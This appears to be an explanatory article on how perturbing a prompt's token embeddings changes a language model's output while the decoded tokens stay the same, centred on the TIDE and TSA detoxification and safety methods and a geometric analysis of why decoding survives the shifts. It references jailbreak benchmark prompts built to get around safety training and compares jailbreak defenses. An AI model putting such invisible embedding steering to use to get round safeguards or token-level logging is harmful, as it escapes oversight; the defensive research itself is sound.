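# Embedding perturbations that change a language model's output while the decoded prompt stays the same

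## What does a language model read when it is given a prompt?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Software first splits the prompt into pieces called tokens and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that the network takes as input. Someone with access to these vectors can change them slightly and get a different answer from the model, even though each vector is still closest to the one for its original token. A change like this, too small to alter any of the words, is called a sub-lexical perturbation.

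Baturay Saglam and Dionysis Kalogerias of Yale University reported this effect. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), they made models' continuations less toxic by adjusting the prompt's vectors. They then applied the method to harmful answers from chat models in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), where the adjusted vectors still matched the original tokens in every case.

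### From a string to a matrix

The prompt "One, two," must be converted to numbers before GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, can read it. A program called the tokenizer first splits the string into the tokens "One", ",", " two" and ",", with the space included in the third token. It then replaces each token with its number in a fixed list of 50,257 entries, called the vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Next token prediction with GPT* (2023) lists the result as 3198, 11, 734, 11. Both commas become 11.

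Most current models use a byte pair encoding tokenizer. To build one, designers start with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge the most frequent pair of neighbours in a large body of text. Each merge adds one token to the vocabulary and one rule to an ordered list. To tokenize a new string, the program splits it into characters and applies the rules in order of priority. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (Jiang and Gong, 2026) describes this procedure formally. A common word usually becomes one token and a rare name several. The procedure has no random step, so the same string always gives the same tokens.

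Vocabularies have grown since GPT-2. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) compares six public tokenizers with vocabularies of between 100,000 and 248,000 tokens, but Mistral Large 2's has only 32,768, according to Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Solar Open Technical Report*. About 100,000 is a reasonable working figure.

The token numbers are only labels, so token 734 has no more in common with token 735 than with any other. The model uses each number to look up a row of its embedding table, which holds one vector per token. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* shows that the table in the smallest version of GPT-2 has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers each. Row 734 is the embedding of " two". Larger models have wider tables. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026) gives about 128,000 rows of 8,192 numbers for Llama 3 70B, or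 roughly a billion numbers in total. Training sets these numbers along with the rest of the model's weights. They don't change afterward, so a given token has the same embedding in every prompt.

Stacking the four rows for "One, two," gives the prompt matrix X, which has 4 rows and 768 columns, or 3,072 numbers. For a prompt of T tokens and a model with d numbers per token, X is a T by d array. In this example, the second and fourth rows are identical because both represent a comma. GPT-2 then adds a different vector to each row to mark its position, so the two comma rows differ before they reach the first layer. Many newer models encode position inside the layers instead.

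### From the matrix to the next token

The main body of the model is a transformer, a stack of layers that each take in a T by d matrix and output another of the same shape. The smallest GPT-2 has twelve layers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) describes the two operations inside a layer. Attention moves information between rows by giving each row a weighted average of values computed from itself and the rows before it. The layer computes the weights from the contents of the rows. A small feed-forward network then transforms each row separately. The layer adds the results to the rows it received, so part of the original signal passes through unchanged. After the last layer, the row that began as the final comma also carries information about "One" and " two".

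The prediction comes from that last row. The model scores it against every token in the vocabulary and so obtains 50,257 numbers, the logits. In GPT-2 the vectors it uses for the scoring are the rows of the embedding table again, though other models keep a second table for the purpose. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The full list of probabilities is the output distribution. For "One, two," GPT-2 puts 39.71% on token 1115, which is " three".

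The program then chooses one token from the distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides all the logits by the temperature before it applies softmax, so a low temperature increases the differences between them. Suppose one token is twice as probable as another at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, the value used in both papers by Saglam and Kalogerias, that ratio is raised to the tenth power, which makes the first token 1,024 times as probable as the second. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

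The program adds the chosen token to the end of the input and runs the model again to get the next one. With greedy decoding, Hugging Face got "One, two, three, four, five, six" and so on. Each new token enters as an ordinary row of the embedding table, below the prompt's rows. The prompt's rows stay in the input, so a change to X can affect every later step. It can do this directly, through attention, or indirectly, by changing an early token in the answer, which then becomes part of the input for every later token.

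After the table lookup turns the prompt's tokens into a matrix of embeddings, a standard transformer no longer uses the prompt's string or token numbers. Saglam and Kalogerias write that the model "reads this matrix rather than the tokens themselves".

### Lengths, angles and gradients

Two prompt matrices can be compared by taking the norm of their difference. The norm of a vector (here always the L2 norm) is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the vector (3, 4) has norm 5. Moving from (3, 4) to (4, 3) is a shift of (1, −1), which has norm √2, or about 1.41. The norm of a matrix is calculated the same way, summing over all its entries.

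The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 12 + 12 = 24. Dividing by both norms gives the cosine similarity, 24/25 = 0.96. Cosine similarity measures only the angle between the vectors, with 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1 although they are 5 apart. Keeping a vector's cosine similarity to its starting point high, as Saglam and Kalogerias's method does for the prompt matrix, therefore limits how far the vector turns, but not how much its length changes.

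The gradient of a function lists how fast the function rises as each input increases. As a vector, it points in the direction in which the function rises fastest. For f(x, y) = x² + y at the point (3, 4), the gradient is (6, 1). A step of length 0.01 in that direction raises f by about 0.061, while a step of the same length at right angles to it barely changes f. For a language model, the function can be the logit of " three" and the input can be X. For the four-token prompt, the gradient has 3,072 entries, one for each number in X.

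### Vectors that belong to no token

The embedding table holds about 100,000 vectors, but the transformer can process any vector in the same space. Its layers multiply, add and rescale whatever numbers they receive, and no part of a standard model checks that the rows of X came from the table. Ordinary training on text uses only rows from the table, although these rows change during training, so the layers receive slightly different versions of each one. The finished model's response to a vector very close to the embedding of " two" is therefore a by-product of training on other inputs. In principle that response could be almost anything, but it would probably resemble the response to " two".

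Researchers have for years given models vectors that are not in the embedding table. The best-known example is the soft prompt, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* as an alternative to retraining a whole model. They placed extra vectors before the embedded text and trained only those vectors on a chosen task, keeping the model's weights fixed. The trained vectors need not match any token. On T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion weights, a soft prompt of five vectors has only 20,480 trainable numbers. With their usual length of 100 vectors, the method matched full retraining of that model on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

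Lester and colleagues reported something close to the later finding in their 2021 paper. They sometimes initialized the extra rows with the embeddings of the words for a task's possible answers. After training, the token embedding nearest to such a row, by cosine similarity, was typically still that of the starting word. The model performed the task with the changed vectors, which would typically still have decoded to the starting words. This doesn't show how much the changes to the vectors contributed and how much came from the words themselves. A soft prompt also adds new rows and serves for every input in a task, whereas Saglam and Kalogerias's sub-lexical perturbations changed the existing rows of one prompt at a time.

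Some recent models that handle images or sound are also trained on input vectors that do not correspond to any token. The 12-billion-parameter model in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), from Google DeepMind, cuts images into patches and audio into 40-millisecond pieces, and projects each directly into the token embedding space. It is not obvious that this training teaches a model anything about vectors close to a word's embedding.

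Other models take in more than X. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, certain layers also look up entries in additional tables, using the numbers of the last few tokens. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, found that zeroing these tables in the DeepSeek model lowered its score on a test about little-known people and works by 36.8 percentage points, more than two thirds of the original score. The tokens alone determine which entries the model retrieves, so a shift in X does not change them. However, the model scales each retrieved entry by a factor computed from the layer's current state, and a shift could alter that factor. Results from models that take in only X, such as the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models in the 2026 safety paper, may therefore not fully apply to models with these tables.

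### Same tokens, different output

Researchers usually convert a vector back to a token by picking the token whose embedding is nearest, but the result can depend on how nearness is measured. According to the Calvin University demonstration, which ranks tokens by dot product, a token's own embedding may score lower than a longer embedding of a different token. This cannot happen with ordinary distance, because an unaltered embedding is at distance zero from itself. Researchers decode vectors this way to inspect the input, and the model never performs this step.

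Let X be the prompt matrix that the table gives for a prompt, and let X′ be a matrix of the same shape in which each row's nearest token embedding is the corresponding row of X. Both matrices then decode to the same tokens, and so to the same text. But the model's output distribution given X′ differs from its output distribution given X, and the difference can be large enough to change what the model writes.

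The model computes the probabilities from the numbers in X, so changing those numbers generally changes the probabilities a little. That does not explain how a shift that leaves each vector closest to its original word can turn a harmful answer into a harmless one.

More familiar ways of disturbing a prompt all change the tokens. A synonym replaces one row of X with a different row of the table, and a typo often replaces one row with several. Changing capital letters can also change the token, since GPT-2 has separate tokens for " her", "Her" and " HER". An invisible character, such as a zero-width space, leaves the text on the screen looking the same, but the tokenizer must encode it, so the list of tokens changes unless the software strips the character out first. Splitting the same string into tokens in a non-standard way, for example by spelling " two" out letter by letter, keeps the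 text but changes the token numbers. In all these cases every row of X is still a row of the table, and a log of the token numbers would show the change. A sub-lexical perturbation does not appear in such a log, and no string that a user could type will produce one, because everything typed passes through the table.

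## What happened when researchers optimized the embeddings of a prompt?

Finding a useful sub-lexical perturbation requires searching among the vectors themselves. Saglam and Kalogerias wrote a program that shifts a prompt's vectors at random several times, generates a text from each shifted version, and scores the texts with an external classifier. It then moves the prompt matrix in the direction that seems to lower the score. Their summary for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, compares this to tuning a radio by ear without opening it.

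Saglam and Kalogerias named the method TIDE (Test-time Iterative Detoxification via Embeddings) in the toxicity paper, submitted in January 2026. They called the April 2026 version for chat models TSA, for test-time safety alignment. "Test-time" means that the method works while the model is running and doesn't change its weights.

### How the algorithm works

Let f(X) be the text that the model writes when it receives the prompt matrix X. The scorer h gives that text a number between 0 and 1, and a higher number means a worse text. The quantity to reduce is

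Φ(X) = h(f(X))

To reduce this function, the algorithm estimates its gradient from the scores alone, which is called a zeroth-order gradient estimate. The gradient is usually computed by working backward through the model and the scorer, but that isn't possible here because both scorers in these experiments are web services that return only scores.

To do so, it generates N random matrices U₁, …, U_N of the same shape as X. Every entry comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It multiplies each matrix by a small number μ and adds the result to X. These trial shifts are the probes. The model writes one text from X and one from each X + μUᵢ, the scorer rates all N + 1 texts, and the algorithm computes

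g = (1/N) Σᵢ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] Uᵢ

Suppose μ is 0.1, the text from X scores 0.8 and the text from one probe scores 0.6. The bracket is −0.2/0.1 = −2, so this probe adds −2U to the sum. The algorithm later subtracts g from X, so this term moves X in the direction of U, which gave the better text. If the probe had scored 0.9, its term would have moved X in the opposite direction. A probe that leaves the score unchanged adds nothing to the sum.

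The formula can recover the gradient of f(x, y) = x² + y at (3, 4), which is (6, 1). With μ = 0.01 and two probes, (1, 1) and (1, −1), the function rises by 0.0701 for the first probe and 0.0501 for the second. Dividing by 0.01 gives 7.01 and 5.01, and the average of 7.01 × (1, 1) and 5.01 × (1, −1) is (6.01, 1.00). Two probes are enough here because there are only two inputs and the probes are at right angles. In general, random probes give the right answer only on average. A ten-token prompt for GPT-2 Large, the 774-million-weight version of GPT-2, has 12,800 inputs, and TIDE uses eight probes for it.

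Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny published the formula in 2017. If Φ is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved, the formula with infinitely many probes gives the exact gradient of a smoothed version of Φ, whose value at X is the average of Φ over random shifts around X. If the gradient of Φ is also Lipschitz, with constant L, the smoothed gradient differs from the true one by at most a constant times μL(Td)^(3/2). A larger μ adds more of this error, while a smaller μ makes the estimate noisier.

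Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that they cannot check these conditions when they can only query the model and the scorer. They still describe TIDE as "near-optimal" steering in embedding space under standard assumptions. The theory is a good reason to try the formula, but the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

The algorithm then divides g by its norm and subtracts η times the result from X, so each step has length η over the whole prompt matrix, no matter how much the scores varied. If the cosine similarity between the new matrix and the original has fallen below 0.2, the algorithm pulls the new matrix back to that limit. The limit is loose, since a cosine similarity of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees. The loop ends when the text scores below a threshold, or after ten rounds.

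The two versions differ in when they stop and which matrix they return. TIDE has a threshold of 0.5 and, in the published pseudocode, takes a step before it first checks the score, so it shifts every prompt at least once. TSA has a threshold of 0.1 and checks the score first, so it leaves the prompt alone if the original answer already scores below 0.1. TSA also keeps the best-scoring matrix it has found, whereas TIDE returns the last one.

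### The settings for each model

The table lists the settings for all nine models. The last column gives the approximate distance a probe moves each token's vector. A vector of d random entries with variance 1 has a norm of about √d, so the distance is about μ√d.

| Method | Model | d | N | μ | η | Probe shift per token, μ√d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIDE | GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 8 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
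| TIDE | Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 8 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| TIDE | Qwen3 4B | 2,560 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| TIDE | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 16 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| TSA | Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 8 | 0.075 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| TSA | Phi-3.5 4B | 3,072 | 8 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| TSA | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4,096 | 8 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| TSA | Qwen3 14B | 5,120 | 8 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| TSA | GPT-OSS 20B | 2,880 | 8 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

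The probes are often much larger than the steps. In GPT-2 Large, a probe moves every token's vector by about 3.6, but a step has a total length of 1.5 across the whole prompt. If 16 tokens shared that step equally, each vector would move by about 0.4.

Saglam and Kalogerias chose the TIDE settings by grid search. For GPT-2 Large, they tested 126 combinations (six values of μ, three of N and seven of η) on about 100 prompts that the model continued in especially toxic ways. These prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, which is also one of their benchmarks. For the other models, they rescaled the grid to the typical length of each model's token embeddings and searched again. For TSA, they tried 24 to 35 combinations of μ and η per model on 75 prompts.

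### Less toxic continuations

The four models in the TIDE experiments had pretraining but no safety training, so they continued whatever text they received. For each prompt, the model generated three continuations of 20 tokens at temperature 0.1. Perspective API, a classifier from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, scored the continuations for toxicity.

The prompts came from three collections. The hardest was the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts, with 1,199 prompts that tend to lead to toxic continuations. The other two were AttaQ, with 1,402 prompts, and BOLD, with 23,679. The models' continuations of these were mostly mild before optimization.

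Saglam and Kalogerias took the highest of the three toxicity scores for each prompt and averaged it over all prompts. They also reported the toxic rate, the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored above 0.5. To check whether the text was still fluent, they measured its perplexity, or how hard it is to predict, under a larger model of the same family. A perplexity of 4 means the larger model was about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones.

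On the RealToxicityPrompts subset, TIDE lowered GPT-2 Large's average maximum toxicity from 0.591 to 0.156. The toxic rate fell from 0.639 to 0.003, or from about 766 prompts to three or four. The algorithm stops early only when the same scorer gives a score below 0.5, so the stopping rule accounts for part of this low rate. Perplexity rose from 4.13 to 5.53, so the new continuations were somewhat less natural.

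Average maximum toxicity also fell for the other three models, from 0.547 to 0.151 for Gemma 2, from 0.341 to 0.144 for Qwen3 and from 0.572 to 0.184 for Llama 3.1. Llama still had the highest toxic rate, at 0.060, and its perplexity rose the most, from 3.54 to 5.21. Qwen3's perplexity fell slightly, from 4.28 to 4.20. The average number of rounds per prompt ranged from 1.63 for Qwen3 to 3.17 for GPT-2 Large.

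Earlier methods for reducing toxicity intervene at other points. DExperts, GeDi, RAD and SASA leave the prompt alone and change the output distribution at each step, so that tokens likely to lead to toxic text become less probable. RAD takes its guidance from a separate reward model, and SASA from patterns in the model's own internal vectors. Both have a strength setting, β. Toxification Reversal and the method in *DeStein* (2024) change the vectors inside the model's layers. DeStein finds "detoxification vectors" by doing arithmetic on the internal vectors for pairs of texts, and blends them in while the model writes. The results for GPT-2 Large on the same 1,199 prompts were:

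| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591 | 0.639 | 4.13 |
| SASA (β = 500) | 0.557 | 0.596 | 4.17 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 0.562 | 4.18 |
| Toxification Reversal | 0.334 | 0.321 | 6.63 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 0.250 | 7.46 |
| RAD (β = 50) | 0.209 | 0.120 | 5.50 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.003 | 5.53 |
| RAD (β = 100) | 0.134 | 0.046 | 7.21 |
| *DeStein* | 0.116 | 0.062 | 8.72 |

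DeStein and the stronger setting of RAD had lower average maximum toxicity than TIDE but produced less fluent text. RAD at β = 50 had almost the same perplexity as TIDE but higher toxicity. SASA made little difference at any strength. Saglam and Kalogerias explain that at temperature 0.1 one token usually has nearly all the probability, and SASA's adjustments are too small to change which token is chosen.

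On the other three models, the researchers compared TIDE only with RAD and SASA, because the remaining methods depend on parts built for GPT-2. TIDE's advantage was small on Llama 3.1, where it had an average maximum toxicity of 0.184 and a perplexity of 5.21, compared with 0.194 and 5.19 for RAD at β = 75.

TIDE had less toxicity to correct on AttaQ and BOLD. GPT-2 Large's average maximum toxicity fell from 0.179 to 0.108 on AttaQ and from 0.059 to 0.038 on BOLD, while perplexity hardly changed. The optimization averaged 1.11 rounds on AttaQ and 1.02 on BOLD, so it stopped after the first round for nearly all prompts. The BOLD result is a little surprising because toxicity fell by about a third even though almost none of the original continuations were above the threshold.

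Optimizing against one classifier may produce texts that this classifier happens to misjudge. To test for this, Saglam and Kalogerias scored the same continuations with Detoxify, an open-source classifier not used in the optimization. TIDE's average scores ranged from 0.091 to 0.123 across the four models. The researchers report that Detoxify gave the original continuations scores similar to Perspective's, so the reduction does not seem to be specific to one classifier. At comparable perplexity, TIDE also scored lower than RAD on all four models, though only slightly lower on Llama 3.1 (0.123 against 0.127).

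They also varied the settings for GPT-2 Large and Qwen3. Increasing the number of probes from 1 to 128 should make the gradient estimate more accurate, but toxicity and perplexity went up and down slightly with no steady improvement. Changing μ had a similarly irregular effect. Raising the cosine limit, which kept the prompt matrix closer to the original, had a more predictable effect, making the continuations more fluent and more toxic.

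The extra work makes TIDE slower than RAD. With eight probes, each round needs nine generated texts, although the software can produce them in parallel. TIDE took an average of 4.42 seconds per prompt on GPT-2 Large, compared with 0.61 for RAD, and 8.99 seconds on Llama 3.1, compared with 1.00 for RAD. A few difficult prompts raise TIDE's averages, and its median on GPT-2 Large was 1.63 seconds.

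These results are all for temperature 0.1. At temperature 1.0, the text varies much more between runs, so a probe may score better by chance. To reduce this noise, Saglam and Kalogerias had the model write eight texts for X and eight for each probe, and used the average score for each. A round then takes 72 texts instead of nine. They tested the result on 25 continuations per prompt for GPT-2 Large and Qwen3.

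For GPT-2 Large, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.912 to 0.324, and the toxic rate fell from 0.991 to zero. None of the 1,199 prompts produced a continuation with toxicity above 0.5. The stopping rule doesn't require this, because it uses only the average toxicity of eight continuations, some of which could still be above 0.5.

But perplexity rose from 7.66 to 13.98, higher than with any RAD or SASA setting in the comparison. RAD at β = 100 had an average maximum toxicity of 0.366 and a perplexity of 12.22. With Qwen3, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.589 to 0.233 and the toxic rate fell from 0.637 to zero, while perplexity rose only from 7.59 to 7.87. The loss of fluency at high temperature therefore depends heavily on the model.

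### Harmful answers from chat models

A chat model with safety training usually either refuses a harmful request or complies with it, so the scores tend to be very low or very high. This could make it hard to estimate a direction from small differences in score.

The researchers chose five such models for the TSA experiments: GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Phi-3.5 and Gemma 3 1B. The scorer was OpenAI's moderation service, which rates a text in 13 categories of harm. TSA uses the highest score. As before, each model answered each prompt three times at temperature 0.1.

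The harmful requests were 400 direct ones from HarmBench, averaging 18 tokens, and 2,000 from WildJailbreak, averaging 142 tokens. Other language models had disguised the WildJailbreak requests with known tricks for getting around safety training. Before a chat model reads a request, software wraps it in a template with markers that show who is speaking. The prompt matrix in TSA includes the rows for these markers, so the probes and steps shift those rows too.

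The table shows how many prompts led to an answer that the moderation service flagged as harmful, before and after optimization.

| Model | WildJailbreak, before | WildJailbreak, after | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 17 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 165 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 218 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5 4B | 126 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 278 | 59 | 42 | 14 |

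TSA left no flagged answers in four of the five models. On the WildJailbreak prompts it had to optimize, Llama needed 1.0 rounds on average and Qwen3 needed 2.1. Gemma 3 needed 5.7, and 59 of its 278 flagged prompts still led to harmful answers, as did a third of its flagged HarmBench prompts. The researchers suspect that Gemma 3's vectors are too short, at 1,152 numbers, or that its safety training was too weak for TSA to reach a harmless answer.

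The moderation service rates the text of a response, not whether the model refused. A refusal that repeats the dangerous details can therefore score high, and a harmless answer to part of the request can score low. The same service also guided the optimization and produced the flagged counts.

For comparison, the researchers ran three other defenses on Llama 3.1. SmoothLLM makes ten copies of the prompt, changes 10% of the characters in each at random, and chooses an answer by majority vote. AdaSteer shifts the vectors inside the model's layers along directions derived from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. RESTA makes ten copies of the prompt's embeddings and adds random noise to the user's tokens in each. It chooses the first ten tokens of the answer by vote, and the model continues from there.

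On WildJailbreak, SmoothLLM reduced the number of flagged prompts from 218 to 122, AdaSteer to 85 and RESTA to 199. On HarmBench, SmoothLLM reduced the number from 17 to 13, but AdaSteer raised it to 22 and RESTA to 25. RESTA is the most relevant comparison because, like TSA, it shifts the prompt's embeddings. The researchers set its noise scale to 0.08, close to the 0.1 that TSA used for its probes on the same model. But RESTA uses no scorer, and it left most of the flagged answers in place. TSA may have done better because it found a useful direction or because the scorer let it keep the best of several attempts.

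The researchers also tested 210 WildJailbreak prompts that look like attempts to get around safety training but ask for nothing harmful. The moderation service flagged at most three answers from any unaltered model and none after TSA. The researchers conclude that the method leaves normal behavior intact. This is true by design for most of these prompts, because TSA does not alter a prompt whose answer already has a harm score below 0.1. The harm scores don't measure whether the answers to the few altered prompts were still useful.

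TSA took about 8 to 29 seconds per prompt, including the wait for the moderation service, depending on the model and the prompts. The researchers tried between 1 and 32 probes and, as with TIDE, the number made little difference. On Llama 3.1, the results barely changed, and even a single probe worked. Gemma 3 was more sensitive to the settings, and extra probes helped it slightly.

### The decoded prompts did not change

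After optimizing the prompts, Saglam and Kalogerias converted the shifted vectors back to tokens. With TIDE, the result was identical to the original prompt "across all prompts and trials". They found the same with TSA.

The TIDE result is broader because TIDE shifts every prompt at least once, and the researchers tested it on four models with three benchmarks containing 26,280 prompts. TSA leaves many prompts unchanged, and those decode correctly simply because their embeddings never moved. The researchers counted only 218 of the 2,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts that entered the optimization on Llama 3.1. Still, the TSA experiments extend the result to longer prompts and to models with safety training. In the first paper, the researchers thought the tokens probably stayed the same because the size and direction of the shift were limited. In the second, they pointed to the large distances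 between token embeddings.

The researchers did not fully describe how they decoded the embeddings for either finding. The TIDE paper and its appendices do not name a rule for choosing the nearest token. In discussing TSA, the researchers refer to each token's Voronoi cell, the region of space closer to that token's embedding than to any other. This suggests that they used Euclidean distance, or at least had it in mind. The rule matters because a vector near the edge of a cell could decode to one token by distance and to another by cosine similarity. Ranking tokens by dot product can decode even an unaltered embedding to the wrong token, so a perfect record would be harder to explain if they had used that rule.

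## Why do the shifted embeddings still decode to the same tokens?

A shifted vector decodes to a different token only if it has moved more than halfway toward that token's embedding. The optimized shifts were short, and hardly any of their movement was toward another token. Saglam and Kalogerias did not report the decoding rule or the distances between token embeddings, so it is unclear how close the shifts came to changing a token.

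### Three decoding rules

There are three common ways to choose the token embedding e that best matches a vector v:

- Euclidean: the smallest distance, ‖v − e‖
- Cosine: the largest cosine similarity, v·e / (‖v‖‖e‖)
- Dot product: the largest v·e

Suppose a model has only three tokens and two numbers per token, and v is (2, 1).

| Token | Embedding | Distance from v | Cosine with v | Dot product with v |
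|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 4 |
| B | (4, 2) | 2.24 | 1.00 | 10 |
| C | (6, −1) | 4.47 | 0.81 | 11 |

The same vector decodes to A by distance, to B by cosine and to C by dot product.

Decoding by dot product favors long embeddings. A's embedding has a dot product of 4 with itself, 8 with B and 12 with C, so A decodes to C even without a shift. A token is decoded wrongly like this whenever another embedding's length, multiplied by the cosine between the two, is greater than the token's own length. At a cosine of 0.5, the other embedding would have to be more than twice as long, so the error may be rare in a real embedding table.

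The Euclidean rule corrects for length. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖v − e‖² = ‖v‖² − 2v·e + ‖e‖²

The first term is the same for every token, so the nearest token is the one with the largest value of 2v·e − ‖e‖². This is a dot product with a penalty for long embeddings. If all embeddings had the same length, the three rules would always give the same token.

*LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a side effect of the penalty, which is that a vector can decode to a shorter token just by shrinking, with no change of direction. Jia and colleagues build language models that generate text by gradually removing noise from vectors, so they need to know when a noisy vector still belongs to its token. The vector (2, 1) in the example is B's embedding at half its length. By distance, B starts to decode to A once it shrinks below two thirds of its length. They use cosine because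 it still decodes the vector to B at any length.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the space into token regions by Euclidean distance, but measures how close a vector is to a boundary by the gap between its two highest logits. Logits come from dot products, so the gap can be zero at a point that is not on a Euclidean boundary.

Saglam and Kalogerias explained the unchanged tokens in terms of Voronoi cells. These cells are defined by Euclidean distance, so testing this explanation requires decoding each shifted embedding to the nearest token by that distance.

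### The halfway test

Let a be the embedding of the original token, b the embedding of any other token and s the shift. The shifted vector a + s is at distance ‖s‖ from a. Its squared distance from b is

‖a + s − b‖² = ‖s‖² − 2s·(b − a) + ‖b − a‖²

The vector is still closer to a if this is greater than ‖s‖², which means that

s·(b − a) < ½‖b − a‖²

Dividing both sides by the distance between a and b leaves the part of the shift that points toward b on the left and half the distance to b on the right. The boundary between the two tokens is therefore flat, halfway between them, and at right angles to the line joining them. The cell of a is the region on its side of all such boundaries, one for each other token in the vocabulary.

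A whole prompt decodes to the same tokens only if every row of its embedding matrix stays in its original token's Voronoi cell. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) defines the cell of a sequence as the product of its tokens' cells, so a single row that leaves its token's cell puts the whole matrix outside the sequence's cell.

A token's safe radius is half the distance to the nearest other token. A shift shorter than this can't reach a wall in any direction. In the example, A's nearest neighbor is B, at a distance of 2.83, so A's safe radius is 1.41. The shift (1, 1) has that length and points straight at B, so it ends on the wall. The shift (−10, 0) is about seven times as long, but the vector stays in A's cell because the shift points away from both B and C.

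### Why a long random shift stays inside

A random shift has a good chance of pointing roughly toward a neighbor in two dimensions, but almost no chance in 4,096. The squares of the shift's components along 4,096 perpendicular directions add up to its squared length, so the component along any one direction is typically 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of its length. To reach the boundary halfway to a particular neighbor, a random shift would typically have to be about 32 times as long as the distance to that neighbor.

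However, there are about 100,000 other tokens, and a random shift needs to reach only one of their walls. Jia and colleagues calculated the chance for each pair of tokens under the cosine rule:

p = Φ̄( (1/κ) √(d(1 − c)/2) )

Here κ is the length of the random shift divided by the length of the token's embedding, c is the cosine between the two tokens' embeddings, and Φ̄(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw exceeds x. If the embeddings are at right angles (c = 0), the shift is as long as the token's embedding (κ = 1) and d is 4,096, then x is about 45. A draw 45 standard deviations above the mean essentially never happens, even in 100,000 attempts.

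The shift has to be far longer to change the decoded token. Adding noise lowers the vector's cosine with its own token, while its cosines with other tokens are small random values, typically around 1/64. With about 130,000 other tokens, the largest is typically 4.44 times that, or 0.069. The vector's cosine with its own token falls to 0.069 when the noise is 14.4 times as long as the embedding, so about half of all tokens should still decode correctly at that length. Jia and colleagues measured a ratio of 14.2 on real embeddings.

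By then the vector has turned about 86 degrees from its original direction, and the original embedding accounts for only about 0.5% of its squared length. About half the time, the vector still decodes to its original token because no other token is a better match.

The calculation treats all the embeddings as being at right angles to each other. This is a good approximation for most pairs, since Jia and colleagues found that over 94% of token pairs in eight pretrained models had a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. If two embeddings have the same length and are at right angles, the safe radius is 0.71 times that length. Half of the tokens would therefore still decode to the same token after a random shift about 20 times as long as their safe radius.

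The tolerable length grows with √d but shrinks only slowly as the vocabulary grows. For GPT-2 Large, which has 1,280 numbers per token and a smaller vocabulary, the same calculation gives a tolerable length between 8 and 9 times that of the embedding.

### Steps, probes and cells in Llama 3.1 8B

Applying this to the experiments requires comparing the shifts with the lengths of the embeddings and the distances between them. Saglam and Kalogerias did not publish the average embedding lengths behind TIDE's settings, but a related model gives an estimate for Llama. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) reports that the average of all the embeddings in Llama 3.2 1B has length 0.35, and that the average cosine between two tokens is 0.13. The squared length of the average vector, 0.35², equals the average dot product between tokens. If the embeddings have roughly equal lengths, this dot product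 is also about 0.13 times their squared length, so their length is about 0.35/√0.13, or 0.97. The calculations below assume a length of 1 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Another experiment provides an estimate of the distance to the nearest token. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained embeddings for new tokens in three models and compared them with 5,000 ordinary tokens. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the new embeddings had a cosine of 0.75 to 0.80 with the nearest existing token. Only 2 to 6% of the ordinary tokens were at least that close to their own nearest neighbors, so at least 94% had no neighbor with a cosine above 0.80. For embeddings of length 1, a cosine of 0.80 corresponds to a distance of 0.63 and a safe radius of half that, 0.32. Llama's embedding table may differ, but 0.32 is a cautious value for most tokens.

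An optimization step is a weighted sum of the random probes. The probes move all the rows by nearly equal amounts, so a step of length η moves each token's vector by about η/√T. The table compares this distance with the probe's μ√d, using an assumed prompt length of 16 tokens for TIDE and the average prompt lengths in TSA's two benchmarks. The chat template adds some tokens to the TSA prompts, so the true steps per token are slightly smaller.

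| | TIDE, 16 tokens | TSA, HarmBench, 18 tokens | TSA, WildJailbreak, 142 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step, whole prompt (η) | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Step per token | 0.075 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Typical part of the step toward one neighbor | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Probe per token | 1.9 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
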